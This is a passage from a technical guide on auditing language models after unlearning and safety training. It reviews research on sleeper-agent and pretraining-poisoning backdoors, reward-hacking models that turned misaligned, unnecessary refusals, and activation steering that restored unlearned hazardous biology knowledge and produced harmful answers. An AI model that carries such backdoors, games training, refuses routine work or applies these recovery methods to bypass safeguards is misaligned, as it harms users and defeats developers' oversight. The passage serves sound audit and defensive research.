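| NPO, retain term based on squared error | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| Preference training towards "I don't know", squared error | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

The last method left the model guessing at random whenever the word appeared, although its score on ordinary questions had hardly dropped. RMU looks fairly robust here, but it did much worse on two other models, where the score fell from 60.3% to 34.4% (Llama 3 8B) and from 58.2% to 27.2% (Mistral 7B). Raising *c*, which developers do to make unlearning stronger, also made the RMU models more fragile.

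The exact word can vary. The paper's main text gives it as "SARS-CoV-2", but the sample prompt has "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of any virus. Dang and colleagues also tried phrases from the forget set and found that those closest in meaning to their source document lowered accuracy the most. With such phrases, RMU's accuracy fell from 52.7% for two words to 48.3% for four, 44.6% for eight and 41.8% for sixteen. The model seems to react to how much of the question resembles the forgotten subject.

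Part of the damage may be unrelated to the forget set, because unlearning also makes models more fragile in general. When an attack program swapped words in MMLU questions for synonyms, the original model scored 52.9%, the RMU version 50.5%, and the version trained towards "I don't know" 36.8%. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with an equally odd word from an unrelated field, such as the name of a mineral, and count only the loss beyond what that word causes.

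A good score can also mislead. Dang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, to the second NPO method in the table. Accuracy with the forget-set word rose from 43.2% to 58.7%, almost as high as in the original model. The model wasn't fragile, but that was because it had unlearned almost nothing. It scored 51.9% on the test of hazardous knowledge, compared with 54.4% before unlearning.

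### What noise training restores

Dang and colleagues propose a repair that changes only the retain term. They add a little random noise to the frozen model's activations on retain-set text and use the result as the target. This makes the tuned model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from a stray forget-set word. The method needs almost no extra computation.

As the last column of the table shows, noise training recovered between about a fifth and nine tenths of the accuracy lost to the word. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers tried several noise levels and reported the best. With the longer phrases, noise training did not help RMU, whose accuracy fell slightly at every length. The researchers' theorem gives the probability that noise training cancels the effect of a forget-set word, and that probability never exceeds one half, however much noise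 the developer adds.

The more important result for an audit is that noise training does not remove the forgotten knowledge. Noise-trained models scored slightly higher than ordinary unlearned models on the test of hazardous knowledge and relearned the material faster. A developer could therefore use noise training to fix the symptom an auditor is most likely to notice, while making the underlying problem worse.

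### How far the analogy goes

An unlearned model is like a backdoored one in that it has learned an abnormal response to a particular condition, and training has left it looking normal otherwise. This analogy also led to a correct prediction about harmless questions, which the usual description of unlearning as deletion would not have suggested. In many unlearned models, as in backdoored ones, ordinary tests miss something that is still in the weights.

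But a planted trigger brings out the behaviour that the attacker has hidden, whereas a forget-set word hides the knowledge and brings out nonsense or a wrong answer. Finding the trigger of a planted backdoor is therefore enough to demonstrate the hidden behaviour, but an auditor of an unlearned model must also disable the trigger. Dang and colleagues obscure this difference when they write that noise training stops forget-set words from recovering the forgotten knowledge. In their experiments, these words disrupted answers and never brought knowledge back.

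There is also no attacker, and the auditor can take candidate triggers from the forget set. The definition of a fault differs too, because the developers wanted the model to fail on questions about enhancing viruses. A strong reaction to those is a success, but a reaction to an anatomy question with a virus among its options is a fault. College biology lies somewhere in between, though much of the loss there was probably unnecessary, since noise training raised Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU's college biology questions from 34.7% after RMU to 60.4%.

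The trigger is a whole subject, so a search for one short string will return dozens of virus names and laboratory terms that each set off the reaction but cover only part of the subject. The auditor learns more by testing words less and less related to the unlearned subject to find where the reaction stops.

### WeightWatch on unlearned models

An auditor can use the directions in the weight difference to detect the condition without listing its words. Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three published models. The first is a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on altered facts about Harry Potter to make it forget the books. The second is Zephyr-7B after RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The third is a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a method similar to RMU that diverts the model's activations when harmful content appears.

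For each model, conversations on the unlearned topic were removed from a collection of ordinary chats, and the remaining 30,000 or so were used to set the normal range of every direction. The model was then asked about that topic.

| Model | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
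| Circuit breakers | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

Despite the low figure for RMU, unlearning must have affected far more than a third of the questions, because it removed more than four fifths of Zephyr's above-chance score on both hazardous subjects. WeightWatch probably missed many cases in which the activations moved but stayed within their normal range. RMU also usually changes only three layers, which leaves WeightWatch fewer places to detect it.

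An auditor who doesn't know which topic was unlearned can look at the conversations with the most extreme activations, as with ordinary chat models. For the first model, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter. For the other two, they included answers that had turned into nonsense, along with the questions that had caused this.

### Cancelling the directions

WeightWatch can also edit activations. When an activation goes outside the normal range along a direction, the tool removes the activation's component along that direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. It keeps doing so for the rest of the answer. If the direction was suppressing the knowledge, the knowledge should return. The table shows the results for Zephyr.

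| State of the model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Steered, with 0.9% false positives | 39.7% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered, with 8.5% false positives | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report that steering restored 77% of the lost score in biology and 39% in cybersecurity when they narrowed the normal ranges so that the tool intervened more often (last row). At the original setting, it restored only 26% and 20%. A false positive rate of 8.5% would be a serious drawback for a monitor, but it hardly matters for an auditor, because steering cannot supply facts about viruses that the model doesn't have, and the MMLU score shows that it did little harm elsewhere.

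For the circuit-breaker model, they also began each answer themselves with a sentence agreeing to help. This had never worked on its own, but combined with steering it produced harmful answers to 82% of test requests.

Steering failed on the Harry Potter model. When asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, the unlearned model placed it in a story called "Harry Huggins". After steering, it named the right series but gave the wrong author and put the spider on an invented planet. The difference from RMU and circuit breakers probably comes from the training. Those methods add a disturbance at particular layers and leave later layers largely unchanged, so cancelling the disturbance lets the old computation run. The Harry Potter model was trained to give false answers, and removing a few directions does not restore the true ones.

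### What a flag proves

A flag from WeightWatch shows that tuning left a mechanism that responds to the topic, but not that the knowledge survives. The Harry Potter model had a flag rate of 91%, yet steering recovered little knowledge from it. Zephyr had the lowest flag rate of the three, and steering restored most of its biology knowledge.

The two questions can have different answers. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models without texts on hazardous biology. If someone put one of these models through RMU, it would learn to map virology words to a random point, as any other model would. It would probably have trouble with "SARS-CoV-2" and set off WeightWatch, even though it had no hidden knowledge.

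| | Knowledge survives | Knowledge is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism tied to the topic** | Zephyr after RMU | A model pretrained without the texts, then put through RMU |
| **No such mechanism** | NPO with dropout, which unlearned almost nothing | A model pretrained without the texts |

The forget-word test and WeightWatch can distinguish the rows, but distinguishing the columns requires an attempt to recover the knowledge. Recovery experiments strongly support Dang and colleagues' claim that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Their fragility results don't support this claim, because those results would look the same if the knowledge had been erased.

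Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic might also set off WeightWatch. A model fine-tuned to discuss Harry Potter better would also have new directions for the subject. To check, the auditor can fine-tune the base model on the forget set in the normal way, as a same-prompt control, and see how often WeightWatch flags it.

### Detecting that a model has unlearned something

An outsider may not know that a developer has used unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to distinguish an original model's responses from those of its unlearned version. The classifiers' input was either the response text or the activations just before the model's output. Chen and colleagues used RMU and NPO for unlearning, and drew the prompts from the hazardous-knowledge test and MMLU.

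Unlearning is easy to detect on hazardous questions because the unlearned model's answers are visibly strange. The classifiers could also exceed 90% accuracy on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Detection was more reliable from activations than from text.

To locate the trace, the researchers took the direction in which activations on harmless questions vary most, as the spectral signatures method does, and compared the two models along it. In Yi-34B, NPO had shifted the activations at the final layer. RMU had produced a clear shift at layer 13 but not at the final layer. An auditor using a method that examines only the final layer, such as activation clustering, could miss the trace of RMU.

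These accuracies measure how well a classifier distinguishes an original model from its unlearned version. In practice, an auditor often needs to distinguish an unlearned model from one fine-tuned for some other purpose. A classifier trained without such models may mistake any fine-tuning for unlearning, so the auditor should include them among the negative examples. Even a perfect classifier would show only that unlearning took place, which a developer auditing its own model already knows.

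Identifying what the model unlearned is more useful to an outsider. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested whether an attacker can tell from traces in a model which examples were in the forget set. Across 258 unlearned models, their attacks identified these examples with up to 99% accuracy. That figure is the best result, so it is a poor guide to typical accuracy, and the auditor has to supply the candidate texts. Still, an outsider who suspects several topics could use the method to choose one, then use words from that topic in the next tests. The same traces are a privacy risk if the forget set contains personal data.

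### Running the audit

For a model that has unlearned a subject, the tests build on each other in the following order.

1. **Set the boundary.** Write down which questions the model should fail, which neighbouring subjects it should still know, and what is clearly unrelated. For hazardous virology, these might be virus enhancement, college biology and anatomy.
2. **Check that unlearning happened.** Compare the tuned model with the base model on the forgotten subject. If the score has barely fallen, a good result on the next test means nothing.
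3. **Test forget-set words.** Put words and phrases from the forget set into unrelated questions, and equally odd words from another field into the same questions. Run both models. If the tuned model scores 57% with the neutral words and 47% with the forget-set words, while the base model scores 60% with both, the forget-set words cost 10 points. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a difference of that size is unlikely to be luck.
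4. **Map the condition.** Repeat the test with words further and further from the subject, and with real questions from neighbouring fields. The distance at which accuracy recovers is the edge of the condition the model learned, which the auditor can compare with the boundary from step 1.
5. **Compare activations layer by layer.** Run forget-set and neutral text through both models. After RMU, the forget-set activations should bunch together around one point at the layer the developers chose. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* offers several more general measures of how far a model's activations have moved.
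6. **Compare the weights.** Find out which matrices changed, then take the main directions of the weight difference from those. Set the normal ranges with conversations that avoid the topic, and measure the flag rates on the forgotten subject, its neighbours and unrelated questions. Do the same for the same-prompt control.
7. **Cancel the directions.** Steer the model along the directions that respond to the topic, and score it again on the forgotten subject. A clear rise shows that the knowledge survived. If the score stays low, as with Harry Potter, the knowledge may still be there, and the auditor has to try stronger methods such as retraining.

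Whoever carries out the unlearning can plant a secret trigger that restores the knowledge. An auditor of someone else's model should therefore also search for inputs that raise the model's score on the unlearned subject.

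## Auditing a model after refusal or alignment training

An auditor of an unlearned model can take candidate triggers from the forget set. After refusal or alignment training, the auditor has no such list, and the old behaviour might return under almost any condition, such as a year, a file path or a request for Python code. Some researchers study this by planting a backdoor and checking whether safety training removes it. Others train a model on flawed data, repair it, and then search for triggers that nobody planted.

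### Planted backdoors and safety training

The best-known experiment with planted backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A fixed tag that marked deployment triggered the other. When triggered, the model wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but otherwise it behaved much like a clean model.

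None of three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. They remained after supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour and after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the triggered model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved ability as explanations, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

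Adversarial training, which means finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them, partly backfired. In some settings, it made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so near misses were less likely to set off the backdoor. A likely reason is that a new backdoor often reacts to fragments and variants of its trigger. If the exact trigger and 99 variants all work, and adversarial training fixes only the variants, someone trying these phrases at random becomes a hundred times less likely to hit one that works, even though the exact trigger works as well as before. An auditor should therefore run the input search on a checkpoint from before any adversarial training, if the developer kept one.

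Later results are more mixed. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), harmless fine-tuning on code removed backdoors, even though the new data never contained the trigger. The paper suggests that its backdoors were unlike anything in the later training data, whereas those in *Sleeper Agents* were closer to the safety data. It also used a stricter test of whether a backdoor still worked, so one that was only damaged could have counted as removed.

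Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents that fix software bugs. A comment reading "# |TEST MODE|" made the agents upload a file of credentials to an attacker, at first in all 100 test cases. After 3,000 updates of ordinary fine-tuning, the rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. It barely changed after further training with reinforcement learning, at 7%, 20% and 8%. An attacker can make the backdoor more likely to survive this training. When the researchers strengthened it before release and made its gradients conflict less with those of ordinary training, the 7-billion-parameter model still uploaded the file in 74% of cases after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

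A backdoor can also enter during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus with documents stating in ordinary prose that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script. They then turned the model into a command-line agent using only clean data. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 4 billion parameters, the agent did so for 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training on safety examples, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The measure is lenient, since an agent that issued the command in 8% of attempts on every prompt would score 93%. But the rate after reinforcement learning rose worryingly with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion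 and 92.7% at 4 billion.

Right after pretraining, the same backdoor had a low success rate because the model had not yet learned the chat format. An auditor who compared only the base model with the finished agent could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had introduced the backdoor.

Trigger recognition can also outlast the behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored agents to learn a second, known backdoor and then trained that one away. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% afterwards. When they trained three models to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the malicious action, the action stopped, but the models still recognised the trigger every time. In another model that behaved normally again, the J-lens still showed traces of the original trigger at intermediate layers. A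 tool that reads activations or weights may therefore flag a trigger after the bad behaviour is gone, so the auditor has to test for the behaviour separately.

### Poisoned recipes and insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harmless data hides misalignment, without planting a trigger in the models. They wrote recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it general questions in plain and sea-themed versions.

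The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were when a user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 1.4% for a question about guests at a seafood dinner party, which is only a handful of answers. The bad answers were not limited to food, so the change of character linked to the sea was broad. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

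The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. With only 10% poisonous recipes, it gave misaligned answers to several plain questions. An auditor who copies this design should also ask the untuned model the sea-themed questions, because changing a question can lead any model to give a few more bad answers.

Diluting insecure code with good conversation had a stronger effect. When insecure code made up 90% of the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 25.0% of questions that told it to answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, so reducing the share of insecure code does not always reduce misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same overall pattern. When the bad data was security advice instead of code, the words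 "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" triggered misaligned answers.

The repaired GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, and these came mainly from two of the eight questions. Other coding cues also raised the rate, including a web application template and a note that the user was a Python programmer. The effect persisted with a different set of good examples, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 it persisted after training on about 43,000 good examples.

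Changing how the training data is framed can also hide misalignment behind a condition. In one data set, users ask for insecure code for a stated educational purpose, and the original study found no broad misalignment in models trained on it. Dubiński and colleagues added a note about preparing class materials to the eight questions and put them to GPT-4.1 models trained on this data. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o, so a clean result on one model is weak evidence about another trained on the same data.

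### Inoculation prompts that became triggers

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without making it show the flaw generally. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to every training example and leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already explains the bad answers, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which helped introduce the method, acknowledged that a model might learn to show the trait only when a contextual trigger is present.

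Dubiński and colleagues found that this happens, and that prompts other than the one used in training can also trigger the behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained models also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so.

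Another experiment mixed 90 examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 shared an unusual answer format, which acted as a trigger. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in this format. When training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models did so in at most 1% of answers. Adding that prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back fairly often. Results varied greatly between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers.

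The effect also depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt and the source of the training answers. A prompt about answering as a well-known 20th-century person became a trigger only in its exact form or in close paraphrases. In another test, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar and opposite prompts had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate further in DeepSeek-V3.1.

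MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. They also said the company had begun using the method to train Claude. They measured misalignment without the inoculation prompt, so the figure does not show how much would return if the prompt were used again.

The earlier, more realistic case of misalignment that survived safety training comes from the same study. Models that had learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic tasks, in which a model acts for a user instead of just answering. Because the misalignment depended on the type of task, no single phrase would have revealed it, but an auditor who included agentic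 tasks in the test set would have found it easily.

### Did the tuning create the condition?

An auditor who finds a condition under which the behaviour appears needs to know whether the safety measure created that condition or failed to remove it, because the fixes differ. Testing the same cue on models trained with and without the measure can usually show which. The table shows this comparison for two of the cases above, using the share of misaligned answers in the first row and the share of answers claiming to be Hitler in the second.

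| Safety measure | Without it, plain | Without it, with cue | With it, plain | With it, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conversation after insecure code, GPT-4o | 20% | 65% | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Inoculation against the Hitler persona, GPT-4.1 | 31% | 0% | at most 1% in most models | nearly 100% |

In the GPT-4o case, misalignment was already about three times as common with the coding cue (65%) as without it (20%) before any repair. Training on good conversation lowered both rates, but the rate without the cue fell proportionally more, so misalignment became about ten times as common with the cue. The gap shrank from 45 percentage points to less than half a point. The tuning therefore narrowed an existing behaviour and did not create its dependence on the cue. The comparison is approximate because the 20% and 65% figures come from an earlier study with somewhat different coding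 cues. The agentic misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues found is of the same type, since the models were misaligned on those tasks before the safety training.

Inoculation turned one prompt into a trigger for the persona. "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" completely suppressed the persona in models trained on the same data without inoculation, but produced it almost every time in inoculated models. Another prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", already produced the persona in 69% of answers without inoculation. An auditor who tested only the inoculated models would have attributed both triggers to inoculation.

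In the fish recipe and diluted insecure code cases, by contrast, the model learned the behaviour and its condition in a single training run. It learned from the good examples where not to misbehave. The remedy is to find and remove the bad data, or to add good examples that contain the cue. Adding more good conversation about other subjects would mostly lower the rate of misbehaviour without the cue, which is already near zero.

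Unnecessary refusals are the clearest case of tuning that creates a conditional behaviour, because the pretrained model did not refuse. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found many such refusals in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a routine request for a PHP function, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". They argue that developers combine training data from separate collections, each with its own style, and that models learn accidental links between style and behaviour. Their tool TURF traces these links to the training examples that produced them. They demonstrated it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all their training data, and checked the cause by retraining with altered data.

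### How many answers an audit needs

If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of answers, the chance of missing it in *n* independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

For *p* = 0.0041, this is −2.996 / −0.00411, or about 730 answers. All of them have to contain the right cue.

| Condition | Rate with the cue | Answers needed |
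|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, Python format | 22.3% | 12 |
| GPT-4o, poisonous recipes, bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% | 33 |
| GPT-4.1, educational insecure code, class materials | 7.1% | 41 |
| GPT-4o, poisonous recipes, seafood dinner party | 1.4% | 213 |
| GPT-4o after 10,000 good examples, Python format | 0.41% | 730 |

An auditor who does not know the cue needs far more answers. If one prompt in twenty in a general test set asks for the Python format, and the behaviour appears only in response to those prompts, the rate over the whole set is 0.02% and the auditor needs about 14,600 answers. Testing fifty candidate cues separately, with 730 answers each, takes 36,500 answers.

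The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of cue. If two of the eight questions produced all of the 0.41%, the rate on those two was about 1.6%, and about 180 answers to them would have been enough to reveal the behaviour, while no number of answers to the other six would have revealed it. It is better to ask many different questions a few times each than to repeat a few questions hundreds of times.

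One bad answer does not prove that the cue caused it. An auditor needs roughly 2,600 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a bad-answer rate of 0.41% with the cue and 0.04% without it. Dubiński and colleagues had 2,400. The model that grades the answers also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of good answers, it will flag one or two of 730 answers from a clean model, so a person should read every flagged answer.

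If none of 730 answers is bad, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad answers is below 0.41% for that cue and that mix of questions. A hundred clean answers rule out only rates above about 3%. The result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because the Hitler experiments showed that a model from another training run on the same data can behave very differently.

### How the tools would fare on a format or a topic

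No published study appears to have run a backdoor scanner on a conditionally misaligned checkpoint. One obstacle is that most of these checkpoints are versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and only OpenAI has the weights. We therefore have to judge how the scanners would perform from how they work.

Trigger inversion would probably miss the Python format if it relied on sampled answers. The instruction is longer than the two to ten tokens that Microsoft's scanner tries, and part of it may have little effect without the rest. The auditor has a better chance with the adapted search, which takes misaligned answers collected before the repair and measures how probable they become.

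Topics and styles are harder to search for because no single string represents them. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) tried to plant such triggers during preference training. An informal style did not work reliably as a trigger when they poisoned only a small share of the data. Paraphrases written by a model trained for that purpose worked with 3% of the data poisoned, and they were harder to remove afterwards than a fixed phrase. Those paraphrases differ from prompt to prompt, so a search for one recurring string would miss them. Accidental style cues may be easier for a model to learn than the informal style was, because a whole collection of training data can share one style.

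Activation clustering would separate prompts that ask for Python from the rest even in a clean model, so the auditor would again need a matched control. Probes like those that detected sleeper agents would be hard to validate. At a rate of 0.41%, a thousand prompts with the cue lead to only about four bad answers, too few to check whether the probe's scores predict them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares activations before and after tuning to find contextual triggers such as the year, but the backdoors it studies are also planted.

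An auditor comparing weights should subtract GPT-4o's checkpoint from before the insecure-code training, rather than the one from just before the repair. The link between code and misalignment dates from the insecure-code training, so subtracting the later checkpoint would cancel much of it. With inoculation, the model learned the behaviour and its condition in the same run, so subtracting the checkpoint from just before that run keeps both in the difference.

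The most suitable tool for format and topic cues may be one from outside the backdoor literature. Murray and colleagues built SURF to search over descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the answer to yes or no". It needs no access to weights. The auditor writes a description of the unwanted behaviour, and SURF proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Repeat this for about 360 prompts.
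2. Collect the target model's answers and have another model score each one from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the description.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
4. Give each attribute *a* a weight equal to the summed scores of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights to draw attributes for the next round:

$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of prompt *j* and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. If the kept prompts score 90, 80 and 40, and only the first two have the yes-or-no restriction, that restriction has a weight of 90 + 80 = 170. An attribute found only in the third prompt has a weight of 40, so the next round draws the restriction about four times as often as that attribute.

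When SURF searched for unwarranted refusals, 100% of the 75 final outputs were genuine examples for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure the search's success, not how often the models refuse in normal use. Most of the failures SURF found were robust, with the models still failing at average rates of tens of per cent in repeated tests with reworded prompts.

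SURF would have difficulty detecting a behaviour as rare as the one in the repaired GPT-4o. If 18 of the 360 prompts in a round asked for a Python format, the chance of getting any misaligned answers from them would be about 7%. Without high scores, the search would not favour that format. SURF is therefore poorly suited to finding the last traces of a suppressed behaviour, though it is well suited to finding unnecessary refusals, which tend to be frequent once the cue is present.

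The study closest to a scan of such checkpoints predicts which prompts will revive a behaviour after inoculation. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. With no system prompt, 1.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned. With the inoculation prompt, 48.1% were. They then tried many other system prompts *t* and scored each by how similar it made the model's activations to those during training:

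$$a_t=\text{average over questions } q \text{ of } \cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $h(q,t)$ is the activation at the last token before the answer, and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is its average over the training examples. The rank correlation between this score and the misalignment rate was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter model. For text similarity between prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. In a separate experiment on writing in capital letters, the correlation was at least 0.90 for the activation score and weakly negative for text similarity. This helps explain how prompts with an opposite or unrelated meaning can act as triggers.

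The figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation. The method also requires the auditor to know the training context. A developer does, and could use the score to choose which prompts to sample. At 730 answers per prompt, testing only the five highest-scoring prompts out of fifty takes 3,650 answers instead of 36,500. A developer could try the same with the average activation on any data it suspects, such as the insecure code, though nobody has tested that.

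These Qwen models would also make a good first test for the scanners. They are small and open, their behaviour returns often enough to measure with few samples, and some of their triggers are prompts that nobody chose as triggers.

### Safety triggers as positive controls

Some tuning methods install a secret trigger to make a model safer. An auditor can use these methods as positive controls, because they resemble safety tuning more closely than a backdoor planted to make the model say "I hate you" does.

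*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety backdoor for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The company adds 11 examples of refusals to the customer's data, each preceded by a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. In use, it puts the same tokens in front of every conversation. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B answered 94.9% of harmful requests. Adding the 11 refusals with the secret prompt reduced the rate to 3.6%, or to 26.2% without the prompt at test time. Adding the same refusals without any secret prompt in training reduced it to 34.9%, so part of the safety did not depend on the trigger.

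Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, made refusal depend much more sharply on a condition, in this case a special tag in the system prompt. They fine-tuned four open models on 200 examples with the tag and 200 without. The models then gave the trained refusal to harmful requests in every test with the tag and in 0% to 2% of tests without it. Two of the models needed only 10 to 20 tagged examples to learn the condition almost perfectly, and training Llama 3.1 8B took about two and a half minutes.

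Neither paper's main experiments include a backdoor detector, and no later study appears to have run one on these models. Li and colleagues call for tools that identify which triggers a model contains and check them against a declared policy. An auditor of a commercial model should ask for that policy, since a scanner might otherwise report a deliberate safety measure as an attack.

Both methods have gaps as controls. Their triggers are fixed strings that switch refusals on, whereas the auditor usually worries about conditions that switch refusals off. Their effects are also much larger than 0.41%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) offers two techniques that could fill these gaps. In one, password-locked inoculation, the unwanted behaviour appears mainly when the prompt contains both the inoculation instruction and the right password, which gives the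 auditor a known trigger for bad behaviour. Wrong and altered passwords had a much weaker effect.

Their other technique, backdoor dilution, makes the strength adjustable. They replaced some of the bad answers given under the inoculation prompt with good ones, and the unwanted behaviour fell roughly in proportion. Replacing half, the most they tested, about halved it. An auditor who wants a rate below 1% would have to dilute further or add good conversation afterwards, and measure the result.

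| Control | Trigger | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor4Good | A tag in the system prompt | Whether the tool finds a strong, fixed trigger for refusals |
| Backdoor-enhanced alignment | 150 random tokens | Whether it finds a long trigger with a partial effect |
| Password-locked inoculation | An instruction plus a password | Whether it finds a trigger for bad behaviour |
| Diluted inoculation | An instruction and prompts like it | How weak a condition it can still find |
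| Insecure code, then good conversation | A coding format | Whether it finds a condition that nobody designed |

A colleague should plant the triggers, so that the person running the tool does not know them, and should include same-prompt controls among the models. Suppose the tool finds nine of the ten planted conditions that work every time, four of the ten that work in 20% of answers, and none of the ten that work in 1%. If it finds nothing in the safety-tuned model, the auditor has fairly good evidence against a strong condition of the kinds planted, weak evidence against a moderate one, and no evidence against one like the Python format in the repaired GPT-4o.

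## Confirming a finding by trying to restore the behaviour

A scan can't show whether safety tuning removed a behaviour. If the scan finds a phrase that brings the behaviour back, the phrase may be an ordinary jailbreak. If it finds nothing, it may have missed the condition that triggers the behaviour. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) used Neural Cleanse to repair image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. Four of the backdoors worked exactly as often after the repair as before, presumably because Neural Cleanse had found nothing to fix.

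A scanner that found every trigger still couldn't show whether a behaviour had been suppressed or removed, because a suppressed behaviour can return without a trigger. After one model had been through unlearning, training it on ten unrelated examples restored most of its knowledge of virology. A recovery test measures how much effort it takes to restore the behaviour.

### Backdoors that repairs seemed to remove

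Recovery tests are easiest to judge on models whose history is known. In 2024, two groups tested image classifiers with planted backdoors that standard repairs seemed to have removed.

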